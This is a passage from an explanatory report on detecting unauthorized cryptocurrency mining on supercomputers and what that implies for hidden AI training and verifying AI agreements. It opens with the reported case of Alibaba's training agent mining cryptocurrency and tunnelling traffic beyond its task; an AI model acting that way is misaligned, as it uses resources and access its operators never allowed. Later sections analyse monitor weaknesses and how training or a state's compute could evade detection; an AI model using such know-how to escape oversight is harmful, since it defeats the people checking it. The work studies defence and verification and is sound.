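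It is also uncertain which model did the mining. The press named ROME, but the passage refers only to "the agent". The passage is in the part of the paper about collecting data, for which the team also ran other language models and recorded how they solved tasks. Because it mentions reinforcement learning and training servers, ROME or an early version of it is the most likely candidate.

No one has independently checked the team's account, and neither the team nor Alibaba responded immediately when Axios asked for comment. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, not official confirmation, and carries a notice that the information does not represent the organisation's views. Its stated reasons for listing the case refer to a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which is unrelated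 to ROME but appears in the Axios article, so the entry was probably generated from that article or one like it.

### What the agent stood to gain

The human miners had an obvious use for the money. Semafor linked the agent's behaviour to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that AI systems with very different aims will seek the same means, such as money or computing power. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour "instrumental side effects", an ambiguous term because "instrumental" implies a purpose that "side effects" does not. They identify no purpose the coins could have served and state that the tasks did not require mining.

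Mining was unlikely to help the agent achieve a high score, although Live Science described it that way. Under the training method in the paper, an attempt earned a reward only if its result passed every test, and coins did not count toward the reward.

The method could still have encouraged mining by accident. The software divided each attempt into stages, each normally ending in a command, and gave every stage of a successful attempt some credit, with later stages receiving more. If the credit shrank by a tenth for each stage further from the end, a mining command five stages before the end would receive 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, of the full credit, although it contributed nothing. If the agent happened to mine in attempts that succeeded for other reasons, training would have made mining slightly more likely. Whether this happened is unknown, because the developers do not report how often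 the agent mined or whether those attempts succeeded.

The American centre could ask its researcher about the suspicious processes. Because an agent has no human motive, investigators cannot rely on its explanation in the same way, but they may have a fuller record of its actions than they would of a person's, including the commands it ran and the output it received.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. The American investigators could not establish criminal intent, and if the developers' account is right, nobody at Alibaba intended to mine. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that China prohibits cryptocurrency mining but had not found the details of the law. Alibaba could therefore be held responsible for mining that diverted its own computing.

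## How monitoring software tells a miner from scientific work

Software can watch for miners when nobody is looking at the machine. The simplest methods reuse records that the scheduler already keeps, and the most laborious measure every node once a second. Each method relies on a difference between mining and scientific work, and raises false alarms when legitimate work resembles mining in that respect.

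### Rules on the accounting log

Some centres already check their accounting logs automatically, mainly to reduce waste. Princeton University's *Job Defense Shield* reads the log with Slurm's own command, along with a summary of each job's processor and memory use, and emails users whose jobs look wasteful. One sample email tells a user that the program cancelled his jobs because they had held graphics processors for nearly two hours without using them. Another says that the user reserved 100 gigabytes of memory for jobs that used 2 to 4.

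A miner would trigger few of these rules because it keeps its processors busy, which the program treats as efficient use. By default, the program warns heavy users whose processor use averages below 60 per cent, or below 15 per cent for graphics processors.

A rule for detecting miners has to check whether a job fits the person who submitted it. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) proposed comparing each job with what the user usually runs and with the work for which the project requested computing time. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, also suggest comparing jobs with a list of programs that nobody should run on the machine.

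The accounting log alone allows only a crude version of this comparison. Suppose the chemist normally runs one four-node simulation a day, which uses 2,304 core-hours, then one evening submits 100 single-node jobs of twelve hours each. Those jobs use 57,600 core-hours, 25 times her usual daily total. A rule that flags sudden jumps would catch a miner who behaved like this, but it would also catch a chemist rushing to meet a paper deadline. Research computing is irregular, so the rule produces little more than a list of people worth a second look.

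Comparing the scheduler's log with the load on the nodes produces fewer false alarms. At Clemson, the miner was discovered through nodes that were at full load when nobody was supposed to be using them. Where the scheduler assigns all the work, there are few innocent explanations for this, such as maintenance or a program that kept running after its job had ended. But the check detects only mining outside the scheduler, because a miner who submits an ordinary job has a log entry that accounts for the load.

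### Names and fingerprints of program files

*Crypto miner process observed*, a rule in Datadog's commercial monitoring product for company servers, raises an alarm when a program starts with command-line options typical of mining software. Datadog marked the rule obsolete in April 2026 and replaced it with one that combines several signs of mining.

Program names don't reliably show what is running on a supercomputer, even when users aren't hiding anything. Many programs are called "a.out", and programs written in Python, which is common in science, appear under the name of the Python interpreter, as *SIREN* points out.

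A fingerprint computed from a file's contents stays the same when the file is renamed. An ordinary hash, like the checksums in the warning that reached Bath, matches only exact copies. Fuzzy hashing can also match files with small differences. SSDeep, the tool that Jakobsche and Ciorba used, cuts a file into pieces, hashes each piece and joins the results into one string. It uses the file's contents to decide where to cut. If it cut every thousand bytes instead, one extra byte at the start would shift all the later pieces and change all their hashes.

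To compare two files, SSDeep counts the characters it must insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one file's hash string into the other's, and converts the count into a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical). The function and variable names in two versions of OpenMalaria, a malaria simulator, scored 79.

Jakobsche and Ciorba tested the method on 5,333 program files from 92 applications that the University of Basel had installed on its cluster. They used about half of the files to train a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. The other half included 852 files from 19 applications that were absent from the training set, and the correct label for these files was "unknown". The classifier reached an F-score of 90 per cent. An F-score combines precision, the share of the classifier's labels that are right, with recall, the share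 of the relevant files that it finds, and is closer to the lower of the two.

The collection contained no illicit software, so the test measured how well fuzzy hashes recognise scientific programs but didn't measure how well they recognise miners. Flagging unknown programs would predictably cause false alarms, because researchers constantly install new software and write their own, and all of it is "unknown" the first time it runs. Comparing programs with known miners would avoid most of these alarms but would miss a miner that resembles none of them.

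SIREN showed that a site can collect such fingerprints from jobs on a working supercomputer. Between December 2024 and March 2025 it collected them from 13,448 jobs and 2.3 million running programs on LUMI, a machine in Finland then ranked eighth in the world. Lost messages left gaps in the data for about 0.02 per cent of the jobs. But the data came from 12 volunteers, out of roughly 200 users active in a month, and a miner is unlikely to volunteer. To find misuse, a centre would have to collect fingerprints from every user.

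Two more projects examine the program's code. *SAMPA*, a prototype from a company and the University of South Florida, scans the files that users submit and scores their similarity to forbidden programs. It examines only the files, so it does not slow the machine down as measurements during a run would. Idaho National Laboratory announced a detector for mining code embedded in other supercomputer applications, according to insideHPC's *Fending Off Bitcoin Mining HPC Thieves* (2021). The laboratory said the detector worked quickly, but this claim needs independent testing because the laboratory was looking for a commercial partner at the time.

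### Traffic to mining pools

Network monitoring requires equipment at the edge of the supercomputer and staff to maintain it, but it can detect communication with a mining pool, the sign of mining that scientific work is least likely to produce. In the ROME incident, the first alerts came from a firewall. *CryptoCatch* (2026) describes a two-stage detector. A classifier first selects traffic whose pattern over time resembles mining, with an F-score of 0.99. The detector then probes the suspected servers to remove false alarms, presumably by contacting them and checking whether they respond as a pool would. It identified 98.66 per cent of the pool addresses in the researchers' dataset. A research centre's live traffic contains far more unrelated connections than a test collection, so a detector has many more chances to raise false alarms.

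Simpler searches look for telltale words. Clemson's system flags traffic from servers with "crypto" in their names, according to EdScoop. It could also flag a server that distributes encryption software, because "crypto" is short for cryptography too. Matching traffic against lists of known mining pools produces fewer false alarms, but the lists must be kept up to date, and a user who only reads a pool's website on a login node may still be flagged.

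*Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes how security staff at one university use three sources in parallel to find suspected mining: warnings from partner institutions and government agencies, traffic to mining pools, and reports of odd behaviour from the machines. After an alert, staff determine whether the suspected machine was mining by searching it for mining files and checking its scheduled tasks and command history.

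A centre could also use its firewall to stop miners from receiving the latest block. Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomist*, object that firewalls can lose packets, and that even a small loss is unacceptable for the enormous data transfers of scientific computing. Password crackers, another kind of misuse, often need no network connection. Both are reasons to monitor the computation as well as the network.

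### Measuring the computation

Peisert's method recorded the messages that parts of a program send one another through MPI, the standard software for communication between nodes. Weather models and molecular simulations each have a recognisable pattern of messages, while mining needs hardly any messages. According to Ates and colleagues, users had to build the recording tool into their programs, and the tool slowed those programs by up to 5 per cent.

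Power measurements avoid both problems because they come from outside the program. In *Catch Me If You Can*, researchers measured the power draw of a rack at NERSC, a supercomputing centre in California, while it ran standard test programs. When only one program was running, they identified most programs with a precision and recall of up to 90 per cent. With several running, *Catch Me If You Can* reports results close to the theoretical limit for the power signal, so a better classifier would have helped little. The combined power draw of many jobs doesn't contain enough information to separate them.

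Taxonomist used far more data. The monitoring software on Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, recorded 721 measurements per node every second, including memory use, processor time and network traffic. Ates and colleagues discarded the first and last 40 seconds of each run and reduced each measurement to 11 statistics, such as its average and spread, giving 7,931 numbers per node. For each of 11 scientific test programs, they trained a classifier to distinguish it from the others. They labelled a program "unknown" if fewer than 75 per cent of the trees in the best classifier agreed on an answer.

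The system recognised the 11 programs perfectly, while an earlier method that used only power data had an F-score of 0.93. Ates and colleagues call this test unrealistic because the training data covered every program and every kind of input. They then ran five mining programs and a password cracker that the system had not been trained on. It labelled almost all of these runs "unknown", which they counted as correct.

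This result is weaker evidence about mining than it seems. Ates and colleagues also tested the system on 58,366 jobs that 28 users had run over six months, and the correct answer for those was also "unknown". If Sandia had raised an alarm for every unknown program, its staff would have received more than 300 alarms a day. The test showed that the system could tell 11 programs from everything else, including miners. To single out miners, a centre would need a classifier trained on them, which the design allows. It would also need to know how often that classifier mistakes a user's job for a miner, a figure that Ates and colleagues did not publish.

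Taxonomist also labelled a job only after it had finished. *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary* (2021) reached F-scores above 95 per cent with a single measurement from the first two minutes of a run. At that speed, a centre could stop a miner before it had used many core-hours.

Processor counters give more detail by tallying events inside the chip, such as the number of instructions of a given kind, and reading them slows the machine very little. RWTH Aachen's instruction-counting rule is the simplest way to use these counters. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* tested a trained classifier on all the currencies that the ten largest pools were mining, because a detector trained on one coin could miss another. Encryption and data-compression programs are likely to cause false alarms, since they may use some of the same instructions as miners.

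### Graphics processors

Many supercomputers now do much of their work on graphics processors, which have built-in sensors that report load, temperature and power draw. In *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2020) used these readings to separate illicit programs from authorized ones on three generations of machines, with over 95 per cent accuracy. Their classifier was a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in order and can therefore classify a job while it runs. PNNL (2020), the laboratory where some of them worked, lists examples of what the network checks, such as how much data moves from the main processor to the graphics processor. A mining program receives and returns little data at a time, whereas many scientific programs move large arrays back and forth.

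Later work suggests that these sensors can distinguish programs much more alike than mining and science. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented readings from 3,430 jobs on a working MIT cluster, each training one of 26 types of neural network. Using one minute of readings from seven sensors, taken from the middle of each job, the best classifier identified the right type 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. With readings from the first minute, the same method was right 82 per cent of the time, probably because all the jobs begin by loading data.

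The MIT figure may be somewhat too high. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings because many jobs used several graphics processors at once. If recordings from the same job ended up in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than classifying new jobs would be. Tang and colleagues do not explain how they handled this.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, kept all the readings from one run together to avoid this problem. They recorded nine sensors once a second in 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor. Their classifier detects AI training rather than mining, and it correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the half-minute stretches they tested. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the stretches without training. The runs without training included 36 of mining and 65 of scientific computing, but the study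 labelled them all "not training", so the result doesn't measure how well the sensors distinguish mining from scientific computing.

The study also found that a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the hardware in its training data. When the researchers trained on eight hardware models and tested on the ninth, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. When they trained on a single consumer card and tested on data-centre processors, it often fell below 50 per cent, no better than chance. A centre that buys a new machine therefore can't assume that its old classifier will work on it.

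*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It reports laboratory readings, taken ten times a second, from one graphics processor while it was idle, training, answering queries, running a stand-in for a mining program, or under one of two kinds of attack. Training pushed the chip to 349 watts and 66 degrees. When the stand-in ran, the reported utilization of the chip's computing units did not match their clock speed. This mismatch is a promising sign, but the chip ran only one program at a time, and real mining software may behave differently from the stand-in.

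Classifiers can also fail completely on work they have not seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a published classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp. The classifier caught all three test runs in which training shared the chip with other work, but it also flagged every recording of a language model reading its prompt, a legitimate task, as training. This suggests that a new scientific program might set off a false alarm in every run rather than in one run out of a hundred.

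Where a test took place and which miners it included matter as much as its score.

| Study | Where the data came from | Mining in the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Catch Me If You Can* | One rack at a working centre | None |
| Ates and colleagues | Working 52-node supercomputer | Five miners, cut off from any real currency |
| Zou and colleagues | Three generations of machines with graphics processors | Illicit programs, a category that covers mining |
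| Tang and colleagues | Working MIT cluster | None |
| Jakobsche and Ciorba | Installed software on a university cluster | None |
| *SIREN* | Working LUMI supercomputer, 12 volunteers | None reported |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Laptop, desktop and cloud processors | 36 runs, counted with science as "not training" |
| *Enhancing Edge AI System Security* | One graphics processor | A stand-in program |

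Several of the methods have run on working supercomputers, but none of these studies reports finding an unauthorized miner among ordinary users' jobs. The Clemson case is better evidence that monitoring can find one, although it provides no error rate.

### One miner among 10,000 jobs

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when miners are rare. For example, a centre might run 10,000 jobs a day, one of which is a miner, and use a classifier that catches 99 per cent of miners and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other jobs. On an average day, the classifier would raise 0.99 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of flagged jobs would be miners. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours a day.

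Accuracy is a misleading measure here. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 9,999 of the 10,000 jobs. Its accuracy would be 99.99 per cent, higher than the classifier's 99 per cent, but it would miss the one miner. A centre therefore learns little from a figure such as "over 95 per cent accuracy" unless it also knows the rate of false alarms.

Catching the last 1 per cent of miners would barely change the workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce it to about one false alarm a day, but proving so low a rate takes a large test. Rahman and Tajdari's collection has 185 ordinary runs without AI. A classifier that made no mistakes on them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Sandia's 58,366 user jobs would be enough, since a rate of 0.01 per cent would produce about six false alarms among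 them.

Many classifiers also assess short stretches of a job separately. If each of the 120 half-minute stretches in an hour had an independent 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, and one alarm were enough to flag the job, 97 per cent of legitimate hour-long jobs would be flagged. The errors are not independent, because a program that looks like mining in one minute tends to look like it in the next. Centres can reduce false alarms by averaging the results over the whole job.

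A centre can also raise the threshold. Many classifiers, including Rahman and Tajdari's, give a probability, and the site decides how high it must be to set off an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold, which misses fewer miners, and a company that rents out computers to prefer a high one, which bothers fewer customers. A high threshold makes sense for a supercomputing centre. Suppose it cuts false alarms to 0.1 per cent but catches only 80 per cent of miners, so that the centre has ten false alarms a day and misses its miner one day in five. Mining pays only if it continues for a long time, so the centre gets another chance the next day, though the miner may well look the same then and be missed again.

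### A second signal and a question to the user

Combining signals reduces false alarms much faster than improving one signal. Suppose the illustrative centre checks each of its 101 flagged jobs for traffic that resembles a connection to a mining pool, and that this check catches nine in ten miners but flags only one in a thousand ordinary jobs. False alarms would fall to about one every ten days, and nine out of ten jobs still flagged would be miners. However, the centre would catch 89 per cent of miners instead of 99 per cent.

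The calculation assumes that the two signals give false alarms on different jobs. Full load, idle disks and a quiet network between nodes don't meet this condition. A large batch of small, independent simulations produces all three, so checking for a second one clears few legitimate jobs. Network traffic works better alongside telemetry because an unusual simulation isn't especially likely to contact unusual servers. Complaints about slow jobs, which may have played a part at CSIRO, also come from a separate source.

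If the 100 daily false alarms come from three or four popular programs, staff can investigate each program once and add it to an exemption list like the one RWTH Aachen proposes. Exempting a program by its file's fingerprint is safer than exempting it by name, because anyone can use the same name.

Clemson used Splunk, a program for searching large volumes of machine records, to combine server logs, processor and memory readings, and data from two network-monitoring tools. It looked for contradictions between these sources, such as heavy memory use on a server where no user's program was running. Nitin Madhok, the administrator, told EdScoop that one kind of data alone gave an incomplete picture. The load prompted an investigation, but his team took several days to establish that mining was the cause.

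The remaining uncertainty is often about whether the user had permission, which no sensor measures. Asking the user takes little effort, and replies to Princeton's automatic emails open a ticket with the support staff. Princeton advises sending such emails sparingly, however, because users then pay more attention to them. If a centre sent out a hundred false alarms a day, its users would soon ignore them. Princeton's software can enforce a minimum interval between messages.

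The answer also helps to tell a dishonest user from a stolen account. At Clemson, the student whose account had mined Monero denied knowing about it, and staff concluded that somebody had hacked the account. Madhok supported this by noting that nobody had exchanged the coins for money, which he checked by watching for look-ups of internet addresses containing words such as "coin". That is weak evidence, because an outsider could have exchanged them from another network. A denial does not prove innocence, but Clemson temporarily revokes access to a compromised account, which stops the mining whoever is responsible.

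## What the mining cases imply for hiding AI training on shared compute

The miners hid from the people who ran the machines, so their cases are good evidence about hiding AI training from a supercomputer's administrators. They are much weaker evidence about a government or company secretly training an AI model on its own supercomputer, because it would be hiding the training from outsiders, and the administrators who catch miners would be on its side.

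Work that a user hides from a supercomputer's operator still shows up in the operator's login records, accounting log and telemetry, which the operator has good reason to check. An operator hiding its own work has the same records, but outsiders can use them only if an inspector can demand them or an employee hands them over, and the operator could edit them first. The Sarov institute announced the mining on its servers because employees had broken its rules, but its security department would have guarded a forbidden program run by the institute itself.

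Someone might hide AI training for the same reason the miners hid their work, to use computing that somebody else pays for. Another possible reason is to evade legal limits on AI training. Researchers who fear catastrophic risks from advanced AI have drafted international agreements that would ban or license the largest training runs, though none is in force. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: states with secret data centres, established AI companies, and academics or others with few resources. An academic using a university cluster would have to hide the training from its administrators, as the miners did, whereas a state or company would have its administrators' help.

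### How much computing a secret run would need

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. By September 2025, the largest estimate from Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 model. The date comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and later models may have used more. Such estimates are rough because companies seldom publish the figure. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used comments about cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

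The Sarov institute's supercomputer reportedly ran at one petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of Grok 4's size would take 5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 16,000 years. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses shorter ones that machines process faster. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, runs 3.6 times as fast with shorter numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). With the same gain, the Sarov machine would still need about 4,400 years.

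Machines built for AI are much faster, but they never reach their peak speed in training, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the training achieves. The time a run takes, in seconds, is then:

FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Alps, the supercomputer at the Swiss national centre CSCS, provides good public figures for utilization. A Swiss team used it to train an openly published language model with 70 billion parameters. According to the team's report, *Apertus* (2025), the training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and would realistically need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions. That is about 212 trillion operations a second per chip, against a nominal peak of 989 trillion, for a utilization of about 0.21. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the successor models,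 gives 0.20 to 0.33 for the large model while it was training, and reports that the effective rate in part of the work was roughly 30 per cent lower than the rate while running.

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientific users in November 2026. It has over 4,000 graphics processors and a peak speed of 20 × 10^18 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Chips usually run about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which the Swiss figures use, so each processor would perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At the Swiss utilization of 21%, Lux would perform 4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.21 = 2.1 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 55 days.

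By contrast, the service agreement for the University at Albany's *AI Supercomputer* limited users to eight graphics processors and seven days per job. The last row of the table assumes that a user has all eight processors year-round and that they are as fast as the chips in Alps.

| Machine | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lux, 4,000 processors | 55 days | 7.5 years |
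| Alps, 4,096 chips | 136 days | 19 years |
| Eight processors at Albany | 190 years | 9,500 years |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits on training runs in four of the draft agreements. One would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, and two would require a licence above 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24 and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Lux would pass 10^22 in about 80 minutes, and the eight processors at Albany would take ten weeks.

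No miner is known to have taken computing on this scale. The CSIRO contractor would have had about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, if he had held all 456 graphics processors of the Bracewell cluster for four weeks and they had been as fast as the chips in Alps.

The largest AI companies have little reason to steal time on a public machine. The two biggest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have as much computing power as 2.1 million H100s, the Nvidia processors that researchers use as a unit of AI computing, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Lux has the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. Secret training on shared machines is therefore most plausible for people who have no large machine of their own, and for models well behind the leading ones.

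### What a user's training run would give away

Traffic to a mining pool is the best single trace of mining, and AI training does not produce it. Someone training a language model can copy in the text at the start and copy out the finished model at the end. The 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of the Swiss run would take about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a few hard disks. The finished model would be 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and copying it out would take about 20 minutes on a one-gigabit connection. Scientists routinely move files of that size. The Sarov miners needed a modem because the network was isolated, but a training run would have worked without one. Training can produce internet traffic if the model practises with tools that can reach the internet, as Alibaba's agent did when it set off the firewall.

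Computing time is a far stronger sign of a large training run than of mining. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy Lux's roughly 500 nodes for 55 days, using about 660,000 of the 3.5 million node-hours the machine offers each year. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that about half of those node-hours go to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, and the rest to the chip maker AMD. Whoever approved the allocations would see that a fifth of the year's node-hours had been used.

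A trainer also has less freedom than a miner to disguise the total computing used. Mining can be split into any number of small, independent jobs, and the CSIRO contractor ran thousands of scripts. The chips in a training run have to exchange results at every step, so they must run at the same time on nodes with fast links between them. The trainer can divide the run into ordinary-looking jobs of a few days each by saving the model and resuming later, but each job still needs a large block of linked nodes. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that methods for training over slow connections are improving, which would reduce the need for fast links.

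Traffic on the fast links between nodes is a weaker sign of training than of mining, because a hundred-node training job keeps the links busy, as a weather model does. Training jobs also save the model to disk regularly, which looks like normal scientific practice.

How much other users notice a run depends almost entirely on its size. A run that filled Lux for 55 days would shut everyone else out, and when European machines closed for a week or two in 2020, the press reported it within days. Hardly anyone would notice a job that had eight or sixteen processors to itself.

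Warnings from other centres would do little to expose an ordinary account holder, because a researcher who trains a model with standard software leaves no traces like those that exposed the Edinburgh intruders. A warning that names the user, like the one American centres shared about the bitcoin miner, would still work against someone who used several machines. Intruders with stolen accounts would be as easy to detect as before, because the break-in leaves the same traces whatever they run afterwards.

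The best protection against a large unauthorized training run is probably that, unlike mining, it needs the staff's help. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers had to overcome storage bottlenecks and stabilise the connections between nodes before the Swiss run would work at full size. The team included people from the supercomputing centre, Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer. For the later models, the centre's engineers and the researchers tuned the training together, and the nodes' memory settings and clock speeds were adjusted. An unauthorized user would have to do without this help or give the staff a reason for wanting it.

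After staff find a training job, they still have to decide whether it breaks the rules. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* lists model training among the "permitted and encouraged" uses of its research machines. Case Western Reserve University's *Acceptable Use Policy for High Performance Computing (HPC) Cluster* prohibits cryptocurrency mining along with unauthorized personal and commercial projects. Where mining is banned, identifying a program as a miner is almost enough to establish a violation. Classifiers also identify AI training well in tests, but staff must then find out whose model it is and what it is for. The American miner's excuse that he was running tests would be much more convincing from someone training a neural network.

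But staff would have better evidence to check that excuse. A training run leaves its text and settings on the centre's disks, along with a series of saved models, without which a failure could lose weeks of work. An administrator or the project leader can compare those files with what the project said it would do. Mining leaves little more than the program and the address that receives the coins.

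There appears to be no documented case of anyone training an AI model without permission on a university or government supercomputer. The incident at Alibaba was the reverse, unauthorized mining inside an authorized training run. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such training doesn't happen. If a centre found a student using a research allocation to train a model for a start-up, it would probably treat this as a breach of its usage rules, with no police statement for reporters to find and no mined coins whose value they could report.

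Small experiments would be the easiest to hide, and they could matter if an agreement restricted AI research as well as large runs. Scher cites a study of the technical improvements behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. One seven-day job at Albany's limit uses the same amount of compute. A researcher could therefore do forbidden work inside a single permitted job, and the accounting log would show nothing unusual. Testing whether an idea works at scale, however, would take a much larger machine, where the researcher would be easier to notice.

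### When the operator keeps the secret

A supercomputing centre's ordinary work would provide most of the cover it needed to hide a training run. Satellite images of Oak Ridge would show the same cooling plant whether Lux was simulating a reactor or training a language model. The electricity bill would change little, since the machine is meant to be busy all the time. A weapons laboratory would also have a legitimate reason to refuse questions, because its ordinary simulations are secret.

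Scientists who lost computing time to hidden AI training on a public machine could still talk about the loss. A state can avoid this risk by using a machine with no outside users, which it does not have to announce. The TOP500 ranking depends on owners submitting results, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China is known to have several machines of the largest class that it does not enter. LineShine was not on the list until it took first place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). An unlisted machine is not necessarily hidden, however. LineShine, for example, is installed at a national centre in Shenzhen and draws 42 megawatts.

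Finding a site that its owner wants to hide is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could detect most undeclared data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, if nobody had tried to conceal them. With active concealment, they think even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice. Outsiders could recognise unconcealed sites by their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. The estimate for these sites relies on one test, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the smallest of which was a university cluster.

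A copy of Lux in an unmarked building would be at the bottom of that range. It would probably draw less than 10 megawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, and it could reach 10^25 FLOP in two months. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the estimate of what satellites can detect is based on open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Electricity records can also help find hidden sites, because data centres draw the same power day and night while most businesses do not. Cryptocurrency mines have the same flat load, so a secret AI site could pose as a mining company. US officials have identified 137 mines, with an estimated average capacity of 75 megawatts.

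An inspector could fairly easily test a claim that the chips had been mining cryptocurrency. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the output of mining proves that the work was done. The inspector could ask for the hashes and compare their number with the electricity used. A claim that the chips had been running weather simulations would take much longer to check, because somebody would have to repeat part of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether such a claim is plausible, and give the example of an AI company that says it spent a billion dollars on weather simulations.

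### What inspectors would ask for

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, is an early proposal for checking machines whose location is known. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat enough of the declared training to confirm that it would have produced the saved copies. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that owners could not leave any undeclared.

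Random inspection works well if the forbidden run is large. Suppose a country had 100,000 chips and secretly used 4,000 of them for a training run. If each of those 4,000 kept a usable record, inspecting 75 of the country's chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.96^75) of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the run had used only 40 chips, the chance would be 3 per cent.

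The records in Shavit's scheme would be harder to falsify than a scheduler's accounting log. But the scheme needs secure chips, and Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary features.

Two years later Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways of checking what large AI machines do. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress on the technical methods, a determined state could get round them. The other three could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

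One of the technical methods, which resembles an audit of an allocation, compares the number of operations the chips could have performed in a period with the number the owner has declared. The result depends on the utilization that inspectors assume. On the Swiss figures, 4,096 chips running for 90 days at a utilization of 0.30 could perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations. If inspectors assumed that rate, an honest operator who reached only 0.21 would declare 6.7 × 10^24, and the difference of 2.7 × 10^24 would look like a secret run well above the strictest draft's limit of 10^24. If they assumed 0.21 instead, a skilled operator who reached 0.30 could hide a run of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar machines have achieved and watching for unexpected patterns in power use. They accept that the method suits only agreements that can tolerate a sizeable margin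 of error.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, several of which would give outsiders the records that supercomputer staff already use. Organisations whose work is close to what is banned would have to keep meeting notes, code changes and a log of their computing jobs, and show them to inspectors on request. Scher thinks governments would accept this more easily than resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978.

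Scher also proposes using software to classify what monitored chips are doing, and compares this to the tools cloud companies offer for detecting unauthorized mining. The comparison is only partly apt, because a cloud customer wants to find the miner and will act on an alarm, whereas a state breaking an agreement would want the alarm to fail. The classifier would also have to distinguish forbidden experiments from permitted ones, which may look alike in the power readings.

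Another of Scher's measures fits shared research machines better. Inspectors would review the code of large training runs on known machines and look for unpublished methods. This could catch a group that develops a new training method on a small secret cluster but wants a bigger machine for the final run. A research supercomputer with thousands of AI chips would be a natural choice for that run. The staff who review applications for computing time could do part of the inspection, provided they were not complicit.

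Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this right, so it is uncertain how well it would work in a dispute about a secret computer. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the strictest of the drafts, the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, in addition to inspections. Each would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

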